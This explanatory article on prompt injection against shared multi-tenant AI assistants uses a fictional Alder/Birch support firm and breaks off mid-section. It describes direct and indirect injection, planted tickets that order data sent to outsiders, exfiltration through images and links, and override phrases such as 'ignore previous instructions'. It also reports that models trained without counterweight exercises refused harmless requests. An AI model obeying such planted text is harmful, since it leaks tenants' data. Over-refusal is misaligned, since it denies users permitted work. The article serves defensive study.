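# Prompt injection that overrides system instructions, and layered defences against data theft

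## How one AI assistant serves several customers

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes a continuation. In the best-known form of prompt injection, instruction override, the text tells the model to disregard or replace its earlier instructions, often with the words "ignore previous instructions". This can be serious when a company has connected the model to private records, because an attacker who redirects the model may also be able to reach those records through it.

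Companies often combine three defences against this kind of data theft. Developers write refusal rules, which are sentences in the model's instructions about what it must not do or reveal. They also add a tenant filter to the functions that fetch data for the model. This filter is a condition in ordinary program code that should limit the results to one customer's records. Finally, they separate the customers' documents so that a search for one customer should not draw on another's. Each defence acts at a different point when the system handles a request.

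### Why customers share one assistant

Much business software runs as a service, where one firm operates the program and many customer organisations, called tenants, log in to it. *Multi-tenant RAG implementation with Amazon Bedrock and Amazon OpenSearch Service for SaaS*, a walk-through from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses a call-centre service as its example. Each tenant accumulates its own product manuals and records of past enquiries, and the assistant uses them to answer that tenant's questions.

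The firm could give every tenant a private copy of the whole system. AWS's *Agents meet multi-tenancy* contrasts this with a single assistant that serves all of them, and the reasons for preferring the single assistant are mostly commercial: economies of scale, lower costs and only one system to manage. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a paper from the software company Red Hat, gives a formula for the saving. If each of N tenants needs M model endpoints (running copies of a model that accept requests), private copies require on the order of N × M endpoints, while sharing requires on the order of M. For 200 tenants and three models, that is 600 endpoints against three. The real saving is smaller, since a busy shared endpoint needs more computing power than an idle private one, but private copies cost money even when nobody is using them.

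The same choice arises for documents. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, a guide for software architects, first describes giving each tenant a separate store. This isolates each tenant's data and performance, and makes it easy for the firm to work out what each tenant costs. It also costs more and requires the firm to run more stores, and Microsoft advises against it for a service with many small tenants. The second option is to put all the tenants' documents in one store, which is cheaper and easier to manage. Data isolation then becomes the most important concern, because every query has to specify which tenant's documents to search. Firms can combine the two options, and many also keep a store that all tenants can read, which in a healthcare service might hold general medical information.

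Arceo and Narsing consider sharing the model less of a problem than sharing the documents. They assume the model may leak anything in the text it receives, so they conclude that the firm must control what enters that text. With that control, they argue, customers can safely use the same model. Their argument does not cover what a model learned in training, which it can repeat to anyone. Microsoft, comparing ways to host a model, rates a fully shared deployment "low" on data isolation but lists large multitenant services as its typical use.

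### From login to reply

An imaginary software firm runs a support assistant for two customers, Alder and Birch. The assistant has an invoice tool, a function that looks up invoices in the firm's database. It also has a shared store of support documents, which holds manuals for both customers, along with old support tickets that belong to either Alder or Birch. An accounts clerk at Alder wants to know why the March invoice is higher than February's.

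The clerk first logs in. This step is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. In the call-centre design from AWS, the login service then looks up the user's tenant and writes the tenant's identifier into a token, a small signed record that accompanies the user's later requests. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a worked example in which several clinics and hospitals use one assistant, describes a similar token that names the user, the clinic and the user's role, and expires after an hour by default.

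Authorisation determines which records the clerk may see. Even a system that authenticates the clerk correctly can show the wrong records if its authorisation rules are missing or wrong. The most relevant definition in NIST's *authorization* entry is the process of verifying that a particular person or program has approval for the action it requests. Tenant membership is only the coarsest authorisation rule. Microsoft gives the example of a healthcare system in which patients may open only their own data and finance staff only financial data, while a clinical auditor may see every patient's. Alder might likewise let its accounts clerks see invoices but not personnel complaints.

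The clerk's question now goes to the orchestrator, an ordinary program between the user and the model that assembles the text the model reads. That text opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For the support assistant, it might describe the job, set the tone and include a refusal rule against discussing other customers. The system prompt can vary between users. OpenAI's *Context management*, part of the documentation for its toolkit for building assistants, describes how the program can write a new system prompt for each request, including the user's name or the current date.

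The orchestrator may next carry out retrieval, which means searching the document store and adding the best matches to the text. Engineers call the whole pattern retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For the clerk's question, the search might return a manual page on usage charges and an old Alder ticket about a similar increase. The search ranks documents by relevance to the question, regardless of whether Alder may read them. In Microsoft's main design, the orchestrator searches before it contacts the model. Other assistants offer the search to the model as a tool to use when the conversation calls for it. Program code performs the search in both designs.

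The manual page cannot tell the clerk what Alder owed in March, so the model needs the invoice database. It has no way to open a database itself. "The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. What the model can do is produce a tool call, a request that the surrounding program run a function, such as a database query or an email. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps:

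1. The program sends the model the conversation and a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, with the name of a function and the values to use in it.
3. The program runs the function.
4. The program sends the result to the model.
5. The model writes a final answer or issues further tool calls.

For the clerk, step 2 is a call to the invoice tool with the two months as values, and step 3 is a query to the firm's database. The loop can repeat many times. Anthropic's version resends the earlier messages each time, with the latest tool result at the end, so the text keeps growing. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, and the firm's program receives the result without running the function.

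Arceo and Narsing point out that assistants invoke tools with their own credentials, not the end user's permissions. The firm's program logs in to the invoice database under its own account, which has to cover both Alder and Birch if the assistant is to serve both. Unless the program passes on the clerk's identity or restricts the query, the database cannot distinguish Alder's requests from Birch's.

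Finally, the model writes its reply, and the program displays it to the clerk. The program usually stores the conversation so that the next question can build on it. These stored conversations are also tenant data. In the clinic example, AWS stores each one under a label that combines the service tier, the clinic and the individual user.

### What the model reads and what the program keeps

The model receives the system prompt, the documents and the clerk's question as one sequence of text. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, writes in its *Chat templates* documentation that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens", which are the words and word fragments that a model processes. Developers write a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directives, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. Software then converts the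 list into a single sequence of tokens, often with special tokens to mark where each message begins or ends.

Those markers work because the model was trained with them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but were trained with different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's. Many models also need a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers indicate how to read the text, but they do not isolate one part from another. David C observes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so an instruction in a document can take effect as if the developer had written it.

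In the clerk's case, the sequence contains the firm's system prompt, the manual page, the old ticket, the question, the tool call and the invoices it returned. It also contains a description of the invoice tool, because OpenAI's software inserts tool descriptions into the system message. The model has only this sequence and its training to work from.

The program has access to much more data than the model. OpenAI's toolkit gives developers a "context object", a bundle of data such as the user's name and ID. Tools can read this object, but the toolkit never sends it to the model. In one example from the documentation, a user asks for "the age of the user". The model calls an age-lookup tool without supplying a name, and the tool takes the name from the context object. The program can keep the login token and database password from the model in the same way. Anthropic likewise notes that the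 model receives a tool's description and result, but never the code that runs in between.

Developers can therefore let the model supply each value a tool needs, based on the text, or have the program supply it from data it already holds. For reliability, OpenAI advises against having the model fill in anything the program already knows. If the user has picked an order from a menu, for instance, the code should pass the order number to the refund function instead of the model. For the support firm, the customer's identity in an invoice query can come from the model, which has read whatever the user typed, or from the program, which has the login token.

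All of this assumes that the support firm runs everything on its own servers, so that Alder's and Birch's users control only what they type. Some assistants instead run the loop of model and tool calls on the customer's own device. Arceo and Narsing warn that a tampered copy of the program can then skip its checks or alter its tool calls.

### Two attacks on the shared assistant

In case 1, the attacker is a user at Alder with a valid login. The user tells the assistant to ignore its rules and show Birch's invoices. This is direct injection, because the attacker types the text into the chat. Authentication has correctly identified the request as coming from Alder. The attack succeeds if the user sees Birch's invoices, whether through the invoice tool or quoted in a Birch ticket from the document store.

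In case 2, the attacker does not need an account. Support systems accept messages from outside, so the attacker submits a ticket that is stored among Birch's documents and contains an instruction to send Birch's data to an outsider. Later, a Birch employee asks the assistant an ordinary question, retrieval selects the ticket as a good match, and the model reads the instruction along with the question. This is indirect injection, in which the injected text sits in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads. The employee has done nothing wrong and is allowed to see everything the assistant fetches. The theft happens when the data leaves through an exit route, which is any channel out of the system, such as an email or a web request.

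Each of the three defences has its own place on the path that both cases follow.

| Defence | Where it acts | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | In the system prompt, as the model writes a tool call or a reply | The language model |
| Tenant filter in the invoice tool | After the model issues a tool call, before the database returns any records | Program code |
| Tenant-separated retrieval | During the document search, before any result joins the model's text | Program code or the document store |

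The clinic example from AWS implements the second and third of these. The program reads the clinic's identifier from the login token and attaches it to each call through the tool server, where it limits which patient records the tool can open. The document search uses the same identifier to return only documents labelled with the user's clinic. Microsoft recommends handling both jobs in a single layer of code between the orchestrator and all the data stores, with no other route to tenant data. In the support firm's system, that layer would control access to both the invoice database and the document store, and it would take the name "Alder" from the clerk's login.

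## What an instruction-override attack is and how it leads to data theft

Both attacks on the support firm depend on text that changes what the model writes. Theft happens only when the surrounding program acts on the model's output, by running a tool call or showing a reply to the wrong person.

### What the attack replaces

*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, formally defines instruction override, which it calls "goal hijacking". A developer writes a system prompt S so that the model pursues a goal G. An attacker then writes an input P that makes the model follow the instructions in P instead of those in S and pursue a different goal, G′. In the paper's example, the developer instructs the model to correct the grammar of a sentence. The attacker submits an order to ignore the instructions and print a hostile sentence, and the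 attack succeeds if the model prints it.

The grammar attack replaces the whole task. In case 1, where an Alder user asks for Birch's invoices, the model still looks up invoices, as the developer intended, and the attacker overrides only the rule against discussing other customers. The definition covers this case only if G includes the developer's limits as well as the task.

Some prompt injections do not override any instructions. In case 2, the ticket that the outsider plants among Birch's documents can add a task, which the model may carry out while still answering the employee's question properly. Instruction override is therefore a narrower category than prompt injection, and an attacker can steal data without telling the model to disregard anything.

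### Jailbreaking, prompt extraction and access-control bugs

Jailbreaking means defeating a model's safety training, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, in which prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted text that the application joins to its developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

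The difference matters for data theft because safety training doesn't reliably teach a model who may see an invoice. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so a developer can train a model to refuse them everywhere. But the model should show Birch's March invoice to a clerk at Birch, while showing it to a clerk at Alder would be a leak. Nothing in the invoice itself looks harmful, so the Alder clerk doesn't need to jailbreak the model to get it.

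Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This makes some sense, since both work through crafted input. But a firm that buys a product labelled "prompt injection protection" cannot tell from the label which of the two it addresses.

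System prompt extraction, also known as prompt leaking, means getting the model to reveal the developer's standing instructions. Attackers often use an override to do it, so the two differ more in what the attacker gains than in method. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. Companies often treat their prompts as trade secrets, so a leak can hurt them. At the support firm, an extraction would expose the wording of the refusal rule but no invoices, unless the developer had put customer data in the system prompt.

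An attacker can exploit a plain access-control bug without trickery. In a common form of this bug, a program takes an identifier from the user and fetches the matching record without checking whether that user may see it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public chatbot that passed order numbers from the conversation to a lookup function. The function did not check who owned the order, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The paper presents the attacker's messages as prompt injections, but the one it reproduces is an ordinary question about an order, which would have worked even on a chatbot that followed its instructions perfectly.

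One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine the attacker calling the tool directly, with no model in between. If the Alder user could get Birch's invoices that way, the firm has an access-control bug, and the override was only a convenient way to reach it. By this test, case 1 involves such a bug whenever it succeeds through the invoice tool. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian come to a similar view of web attacks in general. They find that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself.

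In Case 2, by contrast, the Birch employee is allowed to open every record that the assistant fetches, so the tool would correctly return the same records if the employee called it directly. Birch's data can therefore be stolen even if the firm's access control has no flaws.

### The cure for SQL injection, and why models lack it

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a form into the text of an SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the expected value early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as a command. An attacker can use this to expose an entire database through a single form field.

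Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. In an example from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the program writes `select * from users where username = ?` and supplies the username separately. The question mark reserves a place for a value. The database only compares what the visitor types with the stored usernames, so a typed command is treated as a username that matches nobody. The programmer does not need a list of dangerous inputs, and the protection holds against inputs that nobody has thought of yet. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare after a decade of breaches.

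In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one parameter for the developer's instructions and others for blocks of data, which the model would interpret differently. One version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters, but attacks in the input still worked. In April 2023 he added a note to the article saying that such "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the then-current architecture of language models.

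Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a language model does not separate instructions from data, David C explains in an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A SQL database engine executes instructions, but stores data or uses it in queries, so a programmer can keep the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it treats the system prompt, the clerk's question and the planted ticket the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and advises organisations to treat it as a risk that remains after every precaution. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

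Role markers in a chat evidently do not protect as reliably as the question mark in a parameterised query, which gives the same protection however the attacker phrases the input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, tested how models use these markers. According to Willison's summary in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, models seem to judge the role of a passage more by its style than by its marker. The researchers reworded attack texts so that they no longer resembled the style of the role they imitated but would still mean the same to a human reader. The average attack success rate then fell from 61% to 10%. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as each study defines it.)

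A stricter model would also face a problem that databases do not, because users often ask assistants about text that contains instructions. A database never needs to treat a username as a command. But if the firm's manual tells customers to open the billing page and select a month, the assistant should understand that instruction and pass it on. It has to use such instructions without obeying any that the user never wanted carried out.

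Some assistants are vulnerable to both kinds of injection. If the developer lets the model write whole SQL queries, an attacker can ask in plain language for a table the developer never meant to expose, and the model may write a valid query for it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that parameterised queries do not prevent this. Such queries protect the values inside a query whose structure the programmer has fixed, but here the model chooses the structure.

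### The attack from 2022 to 2026

The company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" could do to services built on GPT-3 what SQL injection does to databases. Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term.

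On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such a trick. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the next day and called it a security exploit, because companies were already building products by joining users' text to a fixed prompt. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea" how to reliably beat prompt injection.

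In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often these attacks worked in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked them with short handwritten inputs. Goal hijacking succeeded if GPT-3 printed a sentence chosen by the attacker, and prompt leaking succeeded if it printed the application's prompt. Success rates reached 58.6% for hijacking with a hostile sentence and 23.6% for leaking. The results depended heavily on wording, and the least effective phrasing leaked the prompt only 2.9% of the time.

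Two other results from the same tests bear on data theft. Hijacking worked 70% of the time when the sentence was harmless and 49.3% of the time when it was violent. One explanation is that training discouraged the model from using violent words but didn't make it any more likely to put the developer's prompt first. If so, the model would be unlikely to refuse a request for invoices, which looks harmless. The most capable GPT-3 version tested was also the easiest to hijack, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's. The other four were hijacked between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time.

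In these early attacks, the attacker was the person typing, and the victim was usually the developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that it worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the text can determine which functions the program calls next. The threats they list include stealing personal data through an assistant that can read and send email.

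Greshake and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can deliver the text. The attacker can place it in web pages that a search will find, emails that an assistant will process, or files in a document store, or can trick users into pasting it into the chat themselves. This last method resembles both direct and indirect injection, since the text arrives through the chat box but the person at the keyboard is the victim. It is therefore useful for a multi-tenant service to ask who wrote the text, because the login identifies only the person who submitted it.

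In tests run in April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observed that simple patterns such as "ignore previous instructions" no longer reliably overrode the newer models they tried. They gave no success rate for these phrases and did not try to improve them. In the same tests, other wordings still got several of the seven models to fetch data they should not have fetched.

Later reports give similar results. Willison describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 messages to an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted its secret. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 720 indirect injection attempts all failed against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which were running inside a coding tool with its own safety checks. Willison accepts that the attacks have become much harder, but he wants more independent confirmation and still advises against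 relying on a model where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. A parameterised query blocks even SQL injection attempts that nobody has made yet, but a run of failed prompt injections doesn't show that future ones will fail.

### Whose authority the attacker uses

If the model may follow the wrong instructions, the damage depends on what it is able to do. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The program has permissions that the attacker lacks, so the attacker can get it to make the request instead of stealing a password.

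In case 1, the deputy is the support assistant and the authority is the firm's database account. Once the Alder user's message leads the model to write a tool call for Birch's invoices, every other component works as designed, so the theft can look like normal traffic in a log that records only the firm's account.

David C argues that the confused deputy is a better guide to prompt injection than SQL injection is. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan for when it goes wrong. David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If an invoice tool accepts any customer's name, an attacker at Alder could read every customer's invoices, but if the program fixes the name to the one in the login token, the attacker can read only Alder's.

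The login token helps less in case 2. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with a legitimate user's authority. It recommends tracking, for every tool call, who delegated authority to whom and where the text that prompted the call came from.

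The delegation record is enough to detect case 1, because the Alder user never had authority over Birch's invoices and so could not delegate it to the assistant. In case 2 the delegation is valid, because the Birch employee asked the assistant for help and is allowed to see the records. The only sign of a problem is that the instruction came from a stranger's ticket. The model has combined that ticket with everything else it read, so the program has no simple way to establish which passage led to the tool call.

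A simple rule makes it unnecessary to trace the instruction. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, according to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that David C quotes. In case 1 the rule has no drawback, since a model that has read an Alder user's message would have only that user's access. In case 2 it would stop the theft, because a model that has read a stranger's ticket could no longer open Birch's invoices or send email for Birch. But it would also stop the assistant from combining tickets with invoices to answer a question, which is much of what the firm built it to do.

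### The three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant. The assistant has access to private data, it reads text or images that an attacker can control, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails because the assistant has no private data to take, never receives the attacker's instruction, or cannot send the data out.

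Stolen data can leave the system through a tool that calls another company's service, but other routes are easier to overlook. When the user's screen loads an image from an outside address, the address itself can contain stolen text, as can the address of a link that the user clicks. When researchers have reported such thefts in commercial products, the vendors have usually responded by closing the route the data took.

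Both of the support firm's cases have all three ingredients, though in different places.

| | Case 1: Alder user asks for Birch's invoices | Case 2: outsider plants a ticket in Birch's store |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Birch's records, through a tool or search that also serves Birch | Birch's records, which the employee may see |
| Attacker's text | The user's own message | The retrieved ticket |
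| Exit route | The reply on the attacker's screen | An email, a web request or a loaded image |
| Authority used | The firm's account | The Birch employee's permissions |

Case 2 is the situation Willison had in mind, in which the user is the victim and the data must be sent to an attacker elsewhere. The three ingredients can come from tools that each seem safe alone. A ticket search can give the model the attacker's text, an invoice lookup gives it private data, and an email function, if the firm adds one, lets it send that data out. Removing the email function may not be enough, because the employee can be tricked into sending the data. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) warns of injected instructions that produce a false error message and ask the user to paste a block of disguised data into the attacker's website.

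Case 1 fits only with some adjustment. Willison addresses people who connect an assistant to their own data, so "private" there means private to the user. At the support firm, it has to mean private to somebody other than the user, untrusted content has to include the user's own message, and external communication has to include an ordinary reply. The last adjustment matches one scenario for TicketOracle, the application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built for their tests, in which the assistant fetches protected user records and discloses them in its answer to the attacker.

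Read this way, the three conditions do describe case 1, but the firm can remove only one of them. Every chatbot reads what its users type and replies to them, so two of the conditions always hold. The third is that the model can reach Birch's data while serving someone from Alder. Program code can prevent that by checking the login, without any judgement from the model. In case 2, by contrast, the employee needs access to Birch's data and the assistant needs to read tickets, so the exit route is the easiest condition to remove.

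Meta's "Rule of Two", a related checklist that Willison describes, can overlook data leaked through the assistant's own reply. It says that an assistant working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" covers harms such as deleting records, which Willison's own conditions leave out because they concern only theft. Meta's diagram explains external communication as sending data to an attacker through web requests or tool calls. On a literal reading, a support assistant that can only look up invoices and answer questions has just two of the properties, a combination the diagram marks "lower risk". But if its invoice tool accepts any customer's name, the assistant can still show Birch's invoices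 to a user at Alder.

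## Refusal rules and other defences that rely on a model's judgement

The quickest way for the support firm to keep Birch's invoices from Alder's users is to add a refusal rule to the system prompt, such as "Never reveal another customer's records". This requires no changes to the invoice tool or the document store. But the program will still run whatever tool call the model writes, so the rule protects Birch only if the model still follows it after reading the attacker's text.

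Three other common defences depend on a model's judgement. Developers put markers or reminders around untrusted text, AI companies train models to rank instructions by source, and firms run detectors that classify incoming text as safe or as an attack. In all three, a model makes a new judgement each time, based partly on text the attacker wrote.

### How the four defences work

A refusal rule leaves an authorisation decision to the model. To apply the firm's rule, the model needs information showing that the user is from Alder and that the invoice belongs to Birch. The developer can state the user's company in the system prompt, but the user may claim in the chat to work for Birch, and the model then has to choose between the two statements. If the invoice tool returns amounts and dates without a customer's name, even a model that follows every instruction cannot apply the rule.

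Some developers write a narrower rule that lists what the model may do and tells it to refuse everything else. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did this for TicketOracle, their test application. Its hardened prompt (a system prompt with added security rules) listed the web addresses and event identifiers the assistant was allowed to use. Security engineers call this an allow-list and usually enforce it in code. In TicketOracle the list existed only in the prompt, and the program would fetch any address the model supplied.

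Delimiters are markers that show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. The support firm's program could put each retrieved ticket between two tags, and the system prompt could tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Developers can also use the sandwich defence, which repeats their rules after the untrusted text so that the model reads the rules last. Like the role markers in a chat, both techniques work only if the model responds to them as intended.

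The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instructions by source, which AI companies teach their models in training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the version OpenAI uses. Instructions from the AI company rank highest, followed by those from the application's developer, the user and finally the results of tool calls. The paper defines the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting from the top. Then, for each source in turn:

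- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply satisfies both;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

The model therefore obeys a lower-ranked instruction only when doing so does not break a higher-ranked one. This gives the right answer in case 1, where the developer forbids revealing other customers' records and the Alder user asks for Birch's invoices. No reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request.

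Case 2 is less clear, because the planted ticket adds a task instead of overriding one. Under the formula, the model can also obey the ticket unless the developer or the employee has forbidden sending data to outsiders. The developer can make the ticket conflict with the developer's own instructions by adding a rule that text in tickets is information and never an instruction. The ticket's rank also depends on where the orchestrator puts it. If the orchestrator pastes the ticket into the employee's message instead of returning it as a tool result, the ticket gets the employee's rank.

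A detector reads text before the main model does and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. The simplest detectors are ordinary code that searches for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They don't depend on a model, but they can only recognise wordings that somebody has listed. Other detectors use a model, either one trained on examples of attacks or a general-purpose one prompted to judge whether the text is an attack. Firms also use guard models, which AI companies train to spot harmful content in chats.

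### What training on the ranking achieves

Guo and colleagues used their dataset to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Each exercise paired a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a conflicting lower-ranked message. A second model, which had no safety training, wrote that message by testing versions on GPT-5-Mini and revising them based on the results. A short program then scored GPT-5-Mini's reply, and training made high-scoring replies more likely.

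A model could score well on such exercises by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers added harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and marked refusals of them as failures. When they left these exercises out, the model's average score for resisting attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. But its score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. At the support firm, such a model might protect Birch slightly better but refuse to show Alder's clerk Alder's own invoices.

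With the full set of exercises, the average score across 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share of prompt injection attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal collection, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The internal collection is fixed, so the perfect score shows only that the model resists those particular attacks.

The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models, and let them revise their attacks after seeing each response. Everyone who broke a given model on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against it, compared with 33 against the original. Adding a monitor, which was the same model checking its own replies for violations, lowered the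 success rate to 7.1%.

Training therefore made attacks considerably harder, but a person with a few dozen attempts and a modest reward still succeeded on roughly one task in nine. In a separate test, the researchers trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, with GPT-5-Mini's weights fixed. The attacker's success rate started low but rose during training. The monitor slowed this rise but did not stop it.

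The sandwich defence, a reminder in the prompt, made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant to prompt injection but slightly reduced its general ability. The trained model gained little resistance from such reminders and lost more general ability, and some of them reduced both. A firm that adds reminders for one model should therefore test them again when it switches to another.

### Hardened prompts against planted text

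Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a hardened prompt against direct and indirect injection. They used TicketOracle, an assistant that answers questions about concerts with a tool that fetches the contents of a web address. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records. Outsiders cannot connect to it, but the assistant can, because its requests come from inside the machine. The researchers left out any check on the address, so only the model's behaviour could stop an attacker from getting the records.

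They ran four direct attacks against seven models, with ten trials of each attack per model. The attacks tried to probe for internal services, fetch user records, delete data, and trigger a change that produced no visible reply. With the plain prompt, five of the seven models were vulnerable to at least one attack. The attack on user records, which is closest to case 1, succeeded in all ten trials against Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1, in seven against Gemini 3 Pro, and in none against GPT-oss, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the hardened prompt, no direct attack succeeded against any model.

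In the indirect attack, the researchers planted text in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the event. The attack never succeeded on five of the models with either prompt. The hardened prompt reduced successes from 5 out of 10 to none on GPT-oss, but on Llama 3.3 successes rose from 6 out of 10 to all 10.

Llama may have done worse with the hardened prompt because it faced a stronger attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that hardening "amplified" the attack, but for the hardened prompt they also added text aimed at the new allow-list. The ten trials took place one after another in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial would. Even ten independent trials without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. The result on Llama still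 shows that a detailed rule can fail every time when an attacker writes text with that rule in mind.

Larger experiments give a better estimate of the average effect. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files, settings and program output that an assistant reads while doing technical work on a computer. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded across 19 models without added defences. The researchers then compared defences on five models, using 20 selected attacks and up to ten tasks on which the assistants were especially vulnerable.

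| Defence in INFUSE | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a guard model | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a guard model | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 41.9% |
| Delimiters naming the type of source | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injection | 14.3% |

The defence that required the fewest resources worked best. The guard models probably did poorly because they check for harmful content, and an instruction to upload a file can look like an ordinary technical step. Paraphrasing, which should break up an attacker's careful wording, increased the attack success rate on two of the five models. The absolute rates need some caution because the researchers deliberately picked vulnerable cases, which raises the rates, but also used a model to judge each run, and a comparison with human judges found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

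The explicit instructions also changed how many legitimate tasks the models completed under attack. The share rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The developer of a support assistant would need to measure how many ordinary questions it still answers, as well as how many attacks it resists.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, found a similar reduction in a different setting. A logic program worked out the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and a language model only had to report it. The attacker planted text nearby to make the model report the opposite. A hardened prompt told the model that the surrounding text was untrusted and that the program's answer was authoritative. Across five small open models, this prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 14%.

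Huang and Deng then wrote two attacks designed to counter the hardened prompt, which succeeded 43% and 22% of the time. The experiment didn't involve data theft, so these percentages don't apply to invoices, but it shows how much a prompt's protection can depend on the attacker not knowing its contents. An attacker can often guess them, since many developers write similar rules, or can extract the system prompt first.

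One of their most successful attacks was a note that presented false information persuasively but contained no command. It worked 71% of the time without the hardened prompt and 18% with it. A rule against obeying instructions in documents does not clearly cover such a note. In case 2, the planted ticket might likewise state that Birch has a new address for its invoices and rely on the model to act on it.

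### Attackers who keep trying

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied how long different defences withstand an adaptive attacker, which changes its attacks based on the defence's responses. They placed three secrets in a system prompt, including an authentication token, and had a second model try to extract them. In each round this model sent ten messages, kept the most successful and used them to write the next ten. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in total.

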